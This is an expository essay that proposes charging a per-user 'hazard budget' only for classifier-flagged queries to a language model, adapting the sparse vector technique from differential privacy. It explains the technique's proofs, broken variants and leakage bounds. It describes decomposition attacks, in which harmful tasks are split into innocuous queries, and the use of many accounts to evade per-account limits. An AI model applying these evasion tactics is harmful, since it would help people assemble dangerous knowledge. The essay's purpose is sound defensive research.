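# Charging a hazard budget only for flagged queries: the sparse vector technique applied to language models

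## The proposal and the ideas it borrows

The sparse vector technique comes from differential privacy, the branch of computer science concerned with publishing statistics about confidential data without exposing the people in it. When an analyst asks a long series of questions about a database, the method tests each answer against a threshold, and only the few answers above it use up a limited allowance of privacy loss. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. Nearly everything people ask is harmless, but a small part bears on weapons, pathogens or computer intrusion, and the companies want to limit how much hazardous information any one person collects. The proposal is to use the same kind of accounting, so that a query counts against a cumulative budget only when a classifier flags it as hazardous.

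### Harm in pieces

The usual safeguard checks each request separately. The model, or a filter around it, refuses openly dangerous questions and lets the rest through. A service that always follows this rule can still supply everything a dangerous answer needs, because someone can ask for the parts separately and assemble them elsewhere. Researchers call this decomposition. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a defence against it, defines the fragments as requests that each look harmless alone but whose answers together are enough to fulfil the original purpose.

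Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe a January 2025 attack in which a vehicle bomb was set off outside a Las Vegas hotel; one person died and seven were injured. The attacker had used ChatGPT beforehand, but according to press reports did not ask it how to build a bomb. The questions were ones that many people ask, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case is a better example of the pattern than of the damage a model can add, since a web search would probably have answered much of this too. Brown and colleagues also cite applicants who used language models to seek remote jobs under false identities. They asked separately for things like cover letters and interview answers, and no single request revealed the fraud.

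Even a better filter faces this difficulty if it looks at only one request at a time. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary users send the same requests as attackers, for their own reasons. Blocking such a request may hurt an ordinary user, and allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece. To tell which, the filter would need to know the other requests and what the person does with the answers.

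This is a reason to limit the total help a user receives, not only the help in each reply. Brown and colleagues argue for a service that records each user's queries and blocks the user once the evidence in that record points to misuse. Sun and colleagues model the problem as a ledger of the capabilities an attacker has gained. Every answer the service releases adds a capability, and the attack succeeds when the ledger holds the full set. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, want to bound leakage, which is how far a whole set of answers raises someone's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. A hazard budget, the simplest version of these ideas, limits the total help towards a dangerous goal that a user may get from a service.

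Glukhov and colleagues also make the comparison with privacy. Early attempts to protect personal data removed names and other identifiers from each record, much as a filter removes dangerous sentences from each reply. Those attempts failed because people could combine several releases, and differential privacy was the response.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Suppose an analyst knows that Mr X is in a medical database. The analyst asks how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X carry it. Both are counts over a large group, but the difference between them reveals Mr X's status. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use this example to argue against relying on a system that refuses any question that would complete such a pair. The refusal can itself disclose something, and if analysts may ask sufficiently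 varied questions, there may be no procedure that recognises every dangerous pair. They state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

Differential privacy deals with this by putting randomness into the answers and measuring what each answer gives away. The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are two datasets that differ in one person's record. Call them x and x′, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the output. In the formulation of Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, M is ε-differentially private if for all neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs

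Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether the record was included. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate answers, and choosing its value is a policy decision.

Differential privacy is narrower than privacy in the everyday sense. It protects what only a person's own record could reveal. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will now think she is at higher risk. Differential privacy permits that inference because the study would have reached the same finding without her record.

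The amount of noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity, Δ, the most that one record can change the true answer. A count has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. The standard method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. The curve's width, called its scale, is set to Δ/ε. With this scale, a shift of Δ in the true answer changes the probability density at any given output by at most a factor of e^ε, which satisfies the definition. For a count released at ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the noisy count is within about 30 of the true count 95% of the time. An error of 30 would be small for a count of 5,000 patients but would make a count of 12 useless.

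Losses add up. If one release costs ε₁ and another costs ε₂, the two together cost at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the rule holds even when the analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. This is basic composition. A hundred releases at 0.1 each cost 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee has become nearly worthless. (Under a slightly relaxed definition the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, which slows the growth without stopping it.)

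Because the losses add, a data holder can treat ε as a privacy budget by fixing the total in advance and stopping before a query would exceed it. Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps the whole interaction within the fixed ε. The US standards agency NIST reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully. The cloud data company Snowflake's documentation page *Working with privacy budgets* describes a system that tracks the loss for each customer account and rejects any query that would take the account over its limit, until the budget refreshes. The refresh accommodates customers, but it weakens the privacy guarantee because an analyst can still use last month's answers. A hazard budget that refilled every month would have the same weakness.

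### The sparse vector technique

A budget of this kind runs out quickly when there are many queries. Splitting a total of 1 evenly over 10,000 counts gives each ε = 0.0001 and therefore noise of scale 10,000, enough to obscure almost any figure a hospital might publish. But Roth (2011) observes in *The Sparse Vector Technique* that an analyst may have reason to expect that only a few of the queries will matter.

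The technique exploits that expectation. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) describes a procedure that takes a private database, a stream of queries each with sensitivity no more than Δ, a threshold, and a cutoff c. It adds random noise to the threshold and fresh noise to each query's true answer, then compares the two. It marks each query "above" or "below" and halts after the c-th "above". Only the "above" marks draw on the budget as the list grows. The privacy proof allows any number of "below" marks, and *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) describes those queries as using essentially none of the budget. The word "sparse" refers to the small number of "above" marks.

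### The borrowed scheme

Put a hazard score in place of the database answer, and the technique becomes a rule for a language model service:

1. A hazard classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous knowledge, scores the query, the draft answer or both.
2. The service compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the service answers and charges nothing.
4. If the score is above it, the query counts as flagged. The service answers, and takes one unit from the user's hazard budget.
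5. Once the user has spent c units, the service refuses all further flagged queries and goes on answering unflagged ones.

Suppose a user sends 10,000 queries and the classifier flags 10. Charging one unit for every query would use 10,000 units of the budget, while charging only for flagged queries would use 10. A service that charged for every query would have to choose between a small budget, which would cut off an ordinary user within days, and a budget of 10,000 units, which a malicious user could use entirely for dangerous questions. Charging only for flagged queries lets the service set the limit c at 10 without cutting off ordinary users.

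It is also gentler than a flat refusal, because a virologist or security engineer with a good reason to ask an occasional flagged question still gets an answer. But an attacker gets the first c flagged answers too, so c must be smaller than the number that would do real harm. There is no agreed way to find that number, and charging one unit per flag treats a faintly relevant answer the same as a crucial one. Researchers in a neighbouring field have met the same difficulty. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), on using a cloud model without revealing private information to it, tests a cap of 16 nats per answer (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The cap preserved most of the usefulness of the answers but was too loose to protect a short secret. A random six-digit code, for example, contains only about 14 nats.

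A service must also decide whose requests count against each budget. The natural choice is to give each account its own, but Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests a service can link together from the requests whose answers reach one person, and these may differ. If one person has ten accounts, each with a cutoff of 10, that person can collect 100 flagged answers without any account showing more than 10. Privacy budgets have the same problem, since two analysts who pool their results have together used both budgets.

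Searches up to December 2026 found no published system or paper that applies the scheme to hazardous knowledge. Similar methods exist for other purposes. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) concerns language models that look up private documents before answering, and it draws on a privacy budget only when a query needs those documents. Once a group of documents has been used a set number of times, the system skips it and looks elsewhere, which is close to step 5. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) addresses copyright by giving a text a fixed budget and using it where the output departs from what a safe model would have written. Both methods can compute the quantity they budget from the system's own probabilities or noise, whereas a hazard budget has to rely on a classifier's judgment.

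### What the evidence has to settle

An unflagged answer may add to a user's dangerous knowledge even though the scheme deducts nothing from the hazard budget for it. In the sparse vector technique, the analyst receives only the word "below" for each query under the threshold. The user of a language model receives a full answer, and decomposition relies on such answers. The privacy proof cannot be assumed to cover this case, because it concerns changes to one record in a database and the hazard scheme has no obvious counterpart to that record.

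Noise on the threshold is essential to the original technique's privacy guarantee. A service that randomised its hazard threshold would charge for some queries just under it and fail to charge for some just over it. That might make the threshold harder for an attacker to locate, or it might only make the charges less accurate.

The classifier can make a false charge, by flagging a harmless query, or miss a charge, by failing to flag a hazard-relevant query, so that the answer uses none of the budget. If it wrongly flags one harmless query in a thousand, a user who asks 10,000 innocent questions gets 10 false charges and, with c at 10, has no budget left for a legitimate question about a pathogen. Raising the threshold reduces false charges but increases missed ones. The budget keeps a running total over many queries, but the classifier in step 1 still judges each query by itself. Someone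 who splits up a harmful task picks requests that look harmless individually, so the classifier is likely to miss the queries that the budget is meant to count.

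## Why below-threshold queries cost nothing in differential privacy

The main idea the hazard budget borrows from the sparse vector technique is that most queries can use none of the budget. For databases this is a theorem, but it holds only under conditions on the noise, the number of "above" results and what the analyst sees. These conditions are easy to break without noticing. Between 2010 and 2015 researchers published at least five versions of the technique that broke one of them, most with a proof of privacy.

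### From rationed questions to free ones

*On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2009) describes a reading of early results on private data analysis that other work had already contradicted. People took the results to mean that, with little noise, nobody could safely answer as many queries as the database has records, so the natural response was to ration queries. Lyu and colleagues credit the 2009 paper with the first form of the sparse vector technique, and Roth and Roughgarden used another form in 2010.

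*A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* (Hardt and Rothblum, 2010) applies this idea to long streams of queries. The data holder keeps a hypothesis, an invented dataset that is its current guess at the real one. When a query arrives, the data holder computes the answer from the hypothesis and runs a threshold test on the error. If the error is small, the analyst gets the hypothesis's answer, and no privacy budget is used. If the error is large, the data holder uses some of the budget to get a noisy answer from the real data, then corrects the hypothesis with it. The error grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, much more slowly than in earlier methods that let the analyst choose queries along the way.

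In this arrangement, the analyst gets a usable number even when a query uses none of the privacy budget. The number comes from the hypothesis, which the data holder built from earlier answers that did use the budget. The only new information from the real data is that the hypothesis was close enough.

Roth separated the threshold test from this machinery in 2011 and taught it as its own method. Dwork and Roth's 2014 book gave a version with a correct proof, which is still in use. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) takes the technique from the book and notes that the book covers only a single threshold and queries of sensitivity at most 1.

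The book's building block, AboveThreshold, stops at the first "above" answer. Wang's *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection* explains how to get up to c such answers by running AboveThreshold up to c times, with a budget of ε/c for each run. Lyu and colleagues found that a single run can return as many with less noise.

### The algorithm

D is the private database, q₁, q₂, … are the queries, Tᵢ is the threshold for qᵢ, and ε is the total budget. As before, Δ is the sensitivity and c is the cutoff. Their Algorithm 1 goes as follows.

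1. Set aside half the budget for the threshold, ε₁ = ε/2. Draw the threshold noise ρ from a Laplace distribution of scale Δ/ε₁, which is 2Δ/ε.
2. Keep the other half, ε₂ = ε/2, for the queries, and set a counter to zero.
3. Take the next query, qᵢ.
4. Draw fresh query noise νᵢ from a Laplace distribution of scale 2cΔ/ε₂, which is 4cΔ/ε.
5. Compare the noisy answer qᵢ(D) + νᵢ with the noisy threshold Tᵢ + ρ.
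6. If the noisy answer is at least as large, output "above".
7. Add one to the counter, and halt for good if it has reached c.
8. If the noisy answer is smaller, output "below" and return to line 3.

Giving each query its own threshold Tᵢ makes no mathematical difference, since one can subtract Tᵢ from the query and compare the result with zero.

The threshold noise stays the same throughout, and the analyst sees neither it nor the noisy answers, only the word "above" or "below" for each query. The scale of the query noise depends on the cutoff c, so the data holder has to choose c in advance. Doubling c doubles the query noise in every comparison, including those that come out "below".

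### One shift for all the "below" results

Proving the guarantee means showing that, for any neighbouring datasets D and D′, every list of results is at most e^ε times as likely on D as on D′.

In a list made up entirely of "below", each "below" may be slightly more likely on D than on the other dataset, because each query's answer may differ by Δ between the two. The ratio of the whole list's probabilities on the two datasets is the product of thousands of these slight differences, so it seems to grow without limit, as basic composition would predict.

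The way out is to compare the two datasets at different values of the threshold noise. Suppose the noise is z when the algorithm runs on D, and z + Δ when it runs on D′. Raising the threshold by Δ makes up for any query whose answer is as much as Δ higher on D′. So for every query

Pr[qᵢ(D) + νᵢ < Tᵢ + z] ≤ Pr[qᵢ(D′) + νᵢ < Tᵢ + z + Δ].

For each query, the probability of "below" on D with threshold noise z is at most the probability of "below" on D′ with threshold noise z + Δ. The right-hand side of this inequality has no extra factor, so multiplying it over ten queries or ten million uses no privacy budget. Let f_D(z) be the probability that all these queries come out "below" on D when the threshold noise is z. Then f_D(z) ≤ f_D′(z + Δ).

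The shift itself does have a price. A Laplace density of scale Δ/ε₁ is at most e^ε₁ times as high at z as at z + Δ. Because the algorithm draws the threshold noise only once, the proof pays this factor once for the whole stream. Averaging over all values of z, Lyu and colleagues get

Pr[all "below" on D] ≤ e^ε₁ · Pr[all "below" on D′].

With ε = 1 the factor is e^0.5, about 1.65, however long the list.

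Now add some "above" results. Write g_D(z) for the probability that the queries marked "above" in the list do come out above. The probability of the full list is

∫ Pr[ρ = z] · f_D(z) · g_D(z) dz.

To handle the "below" results, the proof has already raised the threshold on D′ by Δ, which makes "above" results less likely. The answer to an "above" query may also be Δ lower on D′, so its noise may need to be 2Δ larger to give the same result. With noise of scale 2cΔ/ε₂, this changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε₂/c). There are at most c "above" results, so together they use at most ε₂ of the privacy budget, and the total is ε₁ + ε₂ = ε. In Wang's easier-to-remember version of this argument, the query noise has to be enough for a query of sensitivity 2Δ.

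A list containing only "above" results also uses no privacy budget per result, because the same argument works with the threshold noise shifted by −Δ instead of +Δ. But a mixed list has only one threshold noise, and the integral needs the same substitution in f and in g. The proof can therefore raise the threshold or lower it, but not both, and each result of the kind the shift does not cover uses some of the budget.

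So the choice of "below" as the result that uses no privacy budget is a convention. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) makes this point about a related algorithm, which could equally count "below" results and stop after a set number of them. That algorithm adds no noise to the threshold and tests every query independently. Without a shared threshold to shift, the small differences between the datasets multiply, so the algorithm cannot satisfy the strict definition of differential privacy on an unlimited stream. It needs the relaxed definition, which allows a small probability of larger privacy losses.

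### What the analyst gets for free

A "below" is the outcome of one noisy comparison. An analyst who asks how many patients have a disease, with a threshold of 500, learns from a "below" that the number is probably under 500, but not whether it is 3 or 430. Under the theorem, returning "below" uses no additional privacy budget, but releasing the number itself would.

Releasing a number as well as the "above" result uses more of the privacy budget. The generalised version by Lyu and colleagues reserves a separate part of the budget, ε₃, for this, which brings the total to ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. When a query comes out "above", the algorithm adds new Laplace noise of scale cΔ/ε₃ to the true answer and releases the result. With c = 10, Δ = 1 and ε₃ = 1, the scale is 10, the same as for a single count released at ε = 0.1. *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025), which tracks the most tightly connected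 part of a changing network, uses a version that releases numbers in this way.

This extra budget covers numbers only for the "above" queries. If the data holder also released a number for every "below" query, each one would use some of the budget, which would run out after a few hundred questions, as an ordinary budget does.

### A worked example

A hospital holds 10,000 patient records. An analyst submits diagnoses one at a time to learn which ones at least 500 patients have. The hospital sets ε = 1 and c = 10, and each count has sensitivity Δ = 1.

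The threshold noise then has scale 2 and the query noise has scale 40. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so the sum of the two has a standard deviation of √(2·2² + 2·40²), or about 57. Splitting the budget evenly over 10,000 counts needed noise of scale 10,000.

Nearly all of that 57 comes from the query noise, although the threshold takes half the budget. That is a poor use of it. Lyu and colleagues worked out which split makes the combined variance smallest:

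ε₁ : ε₂ = 1 : (2c)^(2/3).

For c = 10 the ratio is about 1 to 7.4, so the threshold gets 0.12 of the budget and the queries get 0.88. The noise scales become 8.4 and 22.7, and the combined standard deviation falls to about 34. The privacy guarantee stays the same.

Counting queries can use still less noise if neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record. Adding a patient never lowers a count, so all the counts that change move in the same direction. Lyu and colleagues call such queries monotonic and prove that half the query noise is enough. The best split is then 1 : c^(2/3), and the standard deviation in the example falls to about 19.

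With noise of this size, a diagnosis with 400 patients, which is 100 short of the threshold, gets a false "above" about 4% of the time under the equal split and about 0.7% of the time under the better split for general queries. Each false "above" counts towards the cutoff, so a run of such diagnoses would typically use up all ten places after about 240 queries with the equal split and about 1,600 with the better one. A diagnosis that no patient has gets a false "above" about twice in a million tries, even with the equal split. A long stream therefore works only when most of its queries fall well short of the threshold.

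### How accuracy changes with the length of the stream

Dwork and Roth's accuracy theorem puts a figure on this for c = 1 and Δ = 1. Suppose the stream has k queries and only the last may come near the threshold or exceed it. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every query more than α under the threshold comes out "below" and every query more than α over it comes out "above", where

α = 8(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε.

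The derivation is short, and *Differentially Private All-Pairs Min Cut Values* (2026) still relies on it. Laplace noise exceeds t times its scale, in either direction, with probability e^(−t). The derivation allows an error of α/2 for the threshold noise and α/2 for the query noise. The query noise has scale 4/ε, so a single draw exceeds α/2 with probability e^(−εα/8), and at least one of k draws does so with probability at most k·e^(−εα/8). Setting this bound equal to β/2 gives the formula. The threshold noise has half the scale and is drawn only once, so its probability of exceeding α/2 is below β/2.

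With β = 0.01 and ε = 1, α is about 98 for a thousand queries and about 153 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the length of the stream adds only about 18 to α, so "below" results reduce accuracy slightly, although they use none of the privacy budget.

Chen and Machanavajjhala's *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) gives a form of the theorem in which the error grows in proportion to the cutoff c. With c = 10, the same derivation gives an error of about 1,500 for a million queries, which is hard to accept in a database of 10,000 people. The bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst noise draw in the whole stream, and most comparisons have much smaller errors.

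The choice of algorithm matters as much in practice. The book's version draws new threshold noise after every "above", so its threshold noise has to grow with c. Lyu and colleagues showed that the redrawing is unnecessary and measured how much accuracy it loses. They used each version to pick the most frequent items in several datasets, with ε = 0.1 and 100 runs of every experiment. On one dataset of 990,002 records, with c = 50, the book's version picked items that were on average only about 30% as frequent as the true top 50, a result the researchers call meaningless. Their own version picked items at least 95% as frequent with each of four budget splits.

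They also found that the exponential mechanism works better than the sparse vector technique when the analyst knows all the queries in advance. It picks items at random from the whole list, with probabilities that rise steeply with their counts. On a dataset with 2.3 million different items and c = 150, the average frequency of the items it picked was 15% below the best possible. The shortfall for the sparse vector technique was 59% with its budget split well and 99% with an equal split. The sparse vector technique is therefore mainly worth using when the data holder has to answer each query before seeing the next, as happens with a chatbot.

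### Versions that lost the guarantee

Of the six versions that Lyu and colleagues compare, only their own and the book's provide the privacy claimed for them. Each of the other four leaves out something that looks unnecessary.

To choose the inputs for a machine-learning classifier privately, Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014) added noise to the threshold but not to the queries. A year later, Chen and Machanavajjhala showed with a two-query example that this gives no differential privacy at all.

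This version of their example uses patient records. Two datasets, D and D′, differ in one record, which reads "diabetes" in D and "asthma" in D′. Nobody else has either disease. The first query counts asthma patients and the second counts diabetes patients, so the answers are 0 and 1 on D, and 1 and 0 on D′. The threshold is 0 before noise is added. One possible output is "below, above".

The output "below, above" appears on D whenever the noisy threshold lands between 0 and 1, which happens about 20% of the time at ε = 1. It can never appear on D′, because the asthma count of 1 would be "below" only if the noisy threshold were higher than 1, and the diabetes count of 0 would be "above" only if the same threshold were 0 or lower. An analyst who sees this output can therefore rule out D′. Because 20% is greater than e^ε times zero for every finite ε, the algorithm is not ε-differentially private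 for any ε. Query noise fixes this by making the output possible on D′, though less likely than on D.

Chen and colleagues (2015), who were generating synthetic data, kept some query noise but dropped the cutoff. Lyu and colleagues show that this version is not differentially private, using a counterexample with 2m queries on neighboring datasets D and D′. On D every answer is 0, and on D′ the first m answers are 1 and the last m are −1. The output of m "below" results followed by m "above" results is at least e^(mε/2) times as likely on D as on D′. With ε = 1 and m = 20 the ratio is at least about 22,000, and it grows without limit as m increases. Each "above" result uses some of the privacy budget, so without a cutoff the total privacy loss keeps growing.

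Lee and Clifton (2014) looked for items that often occur together in shopping baskets and similar records. Their algorithm stops after c "above" results, but its query noise mistakenly does not grow with c. It still has a privacy guarantee, but a much weaker one than they stated. For counts, the true privacy loss is (1 + 3c)/4 times the stated ε. They used values of c from 50 to 400, so the loss was about 38 to 300 times what they stated.

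The version in Roth's lecture notes has both a cutoff and query noise, but it wrongly releases the noisy answer that passed the test along with each "above". Anyone who sees that number knows that the noisy threshold is no higher. The proof for "below" results requires shifting the threshold noise by Δ, which no longer works when the output has fixed an upper limit for it. In the counterexample for this version, with c = 1, the algorithm outputs m "below" results and then a number, and the probabilities of this output on two neighbouring datasets differ by a factor of e^((m − 1)ε/2). The privacy loss therefore grows with the number of "below" results. This is why the generalised algorithm draws new noise before it releases a number.

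Roth had taken the method from Hardt and Rothblum, whose version had another error. Their test measures the absolute difference between the hypothesis's answer and the true one, but they added the query noise before taking the absolute value. The result could never be negative, so a single "above" could again reveal something about the threshold noise. Adding the noise after taking the absolute value fixes this, and Lyu and colleagues judge that Hardt and Rothblum's main results still hold.

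Besides lacking a valid proof, the version without query noise let Chen and Machanavajjhala extract real data. They attacked it on four real datasets, each a table of 4,096 cells containing counts of people or items. For every pair of cells, they asked whether one count exceeded the other by more than the threshold. With no query noise, all the comparisons used the same hidden threshold and had no other error, so they could group cells with identical results and order the groups by the size of their counts. They then used half the stated budget to get a noisy total for each group and divided that total by the number of cells in the group.

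At a stated ε of 1, they recovered the exact count for 80% to 99% of the cells, depending on the dataset. At 0.1, which ought to give strong protection, they still recovered 48% to 98%. They did best on cells with counts from 0 to 5, which are the most likely to identify a particular person, recovering at least 96% of them in every setting.

### How the proofs went wrong

The proofs for the three versions from 2014 and 2015 share one error. They handle the "below" results by shifting the threshold up and the "above" results by shifting it down, find that each group costs ε/2, and add the two. This would be valid if the algorithm used one threshold noise for the "below" results and drew another for the "above" results. In symbols, the proofs replace the integral of a product with a product of integrals:

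∫ p(z) f(z) g(z) dz = ∫ p(z) f(z) dz · ∫ p(z) g(z) dz,

which is false in general. Chen and Machanavajjhala explain the mistake in terms of what the earlier results reveal. Once a query with the answer 5 has come out "below" and there is no query noise, the noisy threshold must be above 5, and a later query with the answer 0 cannot come out "above". The faulty formula gives that sequence a positive probability.

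This argument is loose enough to prove false claims too. According to Lyu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues dropped the cutoff because they noticed that Lee and Clifton's proof never used it. Stoddard and colleagues dropped the query noise because the proof did not need that either. Both observations were correct, and might have been taken as signs that the proof was flawed.

Roth's proof fails at a different step. It treats the probability of releasing a particular number as depending only on the query noise, and omits the condition that the number must also exceed the noisy threshold. The calculation therefore ignores the link between the number and the threshold, which is still present in the output.

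The refutation was also flawed. Chen and Machanavajjhala tried to show that threshold testing without a cutoff is never private, even with query noise. They repeated each of their two queries t times and argued that the ratio between the output probabilities on the two datasets is at least κ^t/2 for some κ greater than 1, so it exceeds any limit when t is large enough. But κ is the smallest ratio over a range of threshold values that widens as t grows, and the ratio falls towards 1 far from the centre of that range. So κ shrinks as t grows, and κ^t is not guaranteed to grow.

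Lyu and colleagues found the error only when they noticed that the same reasoning would show their own Algorithm 1, which they had proved private, to be non-private. The refutation's conclusion was still right. In the counterexample with answers of 0 on one dataset and 1 and −1 on the other, the ratio for each pair of queries is at least e^(ε/2) wherever the threshold falls, so the proof does not need to restrict the threshold to a range. Zhang and colleagues published their own proofs in 2016.

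### What machines have checked

This record is a good reason to have a computer check the proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) does so in Lean, a programming language in which the computer verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The resulting library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon Web Services uses its verified code to draw random noise in its privacy products.

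The library includes AboveThreshold as Dwork and Roth wrote it. The researchers rewrote the program in stages, proving at each stage that its output distribution had not changed, until its form matched Dwork and Roth's argument. From there, the privacy proof uses the familiar shift of the threshold. The researchers then proved that running the algorithm c times, at ε each, is cε-differentially private.

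The proof covers somewhat less than the theorem on paper. It uses Laplace noise restricted to whole numbers, which helps in practice because rounding decimal fractions in ordinary computer arithmetic has caused privacy breaches. It also adds an assumption to ensure that the program eventually stops, since an endless stream of queries might never produce an "above". It is enough, for instance, that no query's answer can fall below some fixed minimum. The privacy argument does not use this assumption.

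The more important restriction is that the queries are fixed from the start. The pen-and-paper theorem lets the analyst choose each query after seeing the earlier results, as any real analyst or anyone probing a chatbot would. De Medeiros and colleagues left this out to avoid modeling the interaction. Their proof also doesn't cover Algorithm 1, which draws the threshold noise only once.

Farzan, Li and colleagues automate the search for a proof in *Efficient Decision Procedures for Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*. They study programs that compare a stream of noisy queries with a stored threshold, and give a procedure that decides whether such a program is private for any finite ε, provided that the program's output reveals which steps it took. The procedure's running time grows in proportion to the size of the program.

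By their criterion, a proof by shifting gives a finite bound on privacy loss only if no step inside a loop adds to that bound. In the sparse vector technique, the "below" step is in a loop because the program can repeat it forever, but it adds nothing because the threshold is shifted. The "above" step does add to the bound, but each one moves the counter towards c, so the program can take it at most c times. Without the cutoff, the "above" step would also be in the loop, and the shift would have to stop both kinds of result from adding to the bound at once, which it cannot do.

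## Whether the guarantee carries over to hazardous answers

The sparse vector technique's privacy proof depends on what the data holder keeps secret and what the analyst sees, and a hazard budget changes both.

| | Sparse vector technique | Hazard budget |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Each person's record in a database | The correct answer to a forbidden question |
| What the test compares with the threshold | A noisy answer computed from the database | A classifier's score for the prompt, the draft answer or both |
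| What a below-threshold result releases | The word "below" | A full answer |
| What a charge buys | The word "above", or a noisy number if the data holder sets aside more budget | A full answer to a flagged query |
| What happens at the cutoff | Everything stops, including "below" results | The service refuses flagged queries and goes on answering the others |

The main mismatch is that the sparse vector technique returns only the word "below" for an unflagged query, while a language model returns a full answer. The classifier has judged that answer harmless on its own, but this doesn't limit how much someone can learn from it when piecing together hazardous information from several answers.

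Privacy researchers sometimes release full answers without charging the budget, but only under a strict condition. In Hardt and Rothblum's method, the uncharged answers come from a hypothesis that the data holder built from answers already charged to the budget. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which a program flips a coin and releases a noisy statistic on heads or a blank on tails. Neither the coin nor the blank depends on the database, so after tails the analyst can ask again with the whole budget intact. The paper generalises this into a rule that sets a charge for each group of possible outputs and deducts only the charge for the output that occurred. The charge is zero only when the database can be shown to have no influence on that output.

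An unflagged answer from a model with hazardous knowledge comes with no such proof, and there is some evidence that such answers leak some of that knowledge. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that commercial models' answers to ordinary, permitted requests measurably leaked information about a secret in the prompt. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a similar effect in short stories, which never included the secret word but often hinted at it through their themes. In both studies the secret was in the prompt and the model was told to protect it, whereas hazardous knowledge is spread through what a model learned in training. The size of the leak may therefore be quite different for hazardous knowledge.

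### A measure of leakage

Glukhov and colleagues offer the closest thing to a theory for the hazard column of the table. They consider a forbidden question and a user who already has some idea of the answer. If the user gives the correct answer a probability of p before the conversation and p′ after it, the leakage is

p′ · ln(p′/p).

Leakage is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A rise in the user's confidence from 10% to 90% leaks about 1.98 nats. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% also multiplies confidence by nine, but the factor p′ reduces the leakage to only 0.02 nats, because the user still has almost no idea what the answer is.

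It also means a service cannot score answers one at a time and add up the scores. Suppose one answer raises a user's confidence from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the next raises it to certainty. Scored separately, the answers leak 0.007 and 6.9 nats. Scored together, they leak 13.8 nats, so adding the separate scores would miss half the leakage.

For their theorems, Glukhov and colleagues therefore use expected leakage, which averages over the answers the service might give and does add up properly. It counts only confidence in forbidden conclusions, so nothing has leaked if a user becomes certain of something false and harmless. If every candidate answer counts as forbidden, expected leakage equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The worked figures below assume this case. Leakage on a question with four equally likely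 candidates is then at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and on a question with a million candidates at most 13.8.

A safeguard satisfies information censorship if the expected leakage over k queries is at most ε, for every choice of queries and every starting belief in a specified set. Here ε is a limit on leakage, not a privacy budget. The condition is weaker than differential privacy in one important way. Differential privacy restricts every possible output, but information censorship restricts only the average leakage, which can be small even if a rare output leaks everything.

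The mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues construct to meet the condition is a good illustration. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise a safe string, such as a blank. To keep expected leakage at ε, the service sets

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak),

or t = 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. For a question with four candidates and ε = 0.01, t is about 0.7%, so the user gets a real answer about once in 139 tries. That answer may give away everything. Someone who sends 100 queries has roughly an even chance of getting at least one real answer. Honest users fare no better, since the usefulness of the service falls to the same fraction t on every query the mechanism covers.

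### Adding up many answers

The composition theorem in the same paper extends a limit on one answer to a limit on k answers:

total leakage ≤ kε + D.

The term D measures dependence between answers by summing, for each answer after the first, the information it shares with the earlier ones given the correct answer to the forbidden question. The theorem counts ε against the budget for every answer, even one that looks harmless, so it has no equivalent of the sparse vector technique's "below" response, which uses none of the budget.

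D can be the larger part. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 999,999. One answer gives a random number R in the same range, and another gives the secret plus R, wrapping around to 0 after 999,999. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, because R could be anything, but the two together reveal it. ε is 0 for both answers, and all 13.8 nats are in D.

Glukhov and colleagues show that D is zero if the model's answers are deterministic, or independent of one another, once the secret is fixed. They suggest this condition could hold when the model has learned a single true answer and its outputs are all deterministic functions of that answer. The condition fails in the example because the answers share a second unknown, R. A dangerous project usually involves several facts that the user does not know, and an answer about one may be useless without an answer about another. So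 it would be risky to assume that D is zero in the cases that decomposition exploits.

The theorem has two further restrictions. It assumes the k queries are fixed in advance, although real attackers choose later questions after reading earlier answers. It also assumes the safeguard ignores the history, because a user can ask each question in a fresh conversation. With a hazard budget, the safeguard does keep a history, which determines when it refuses.

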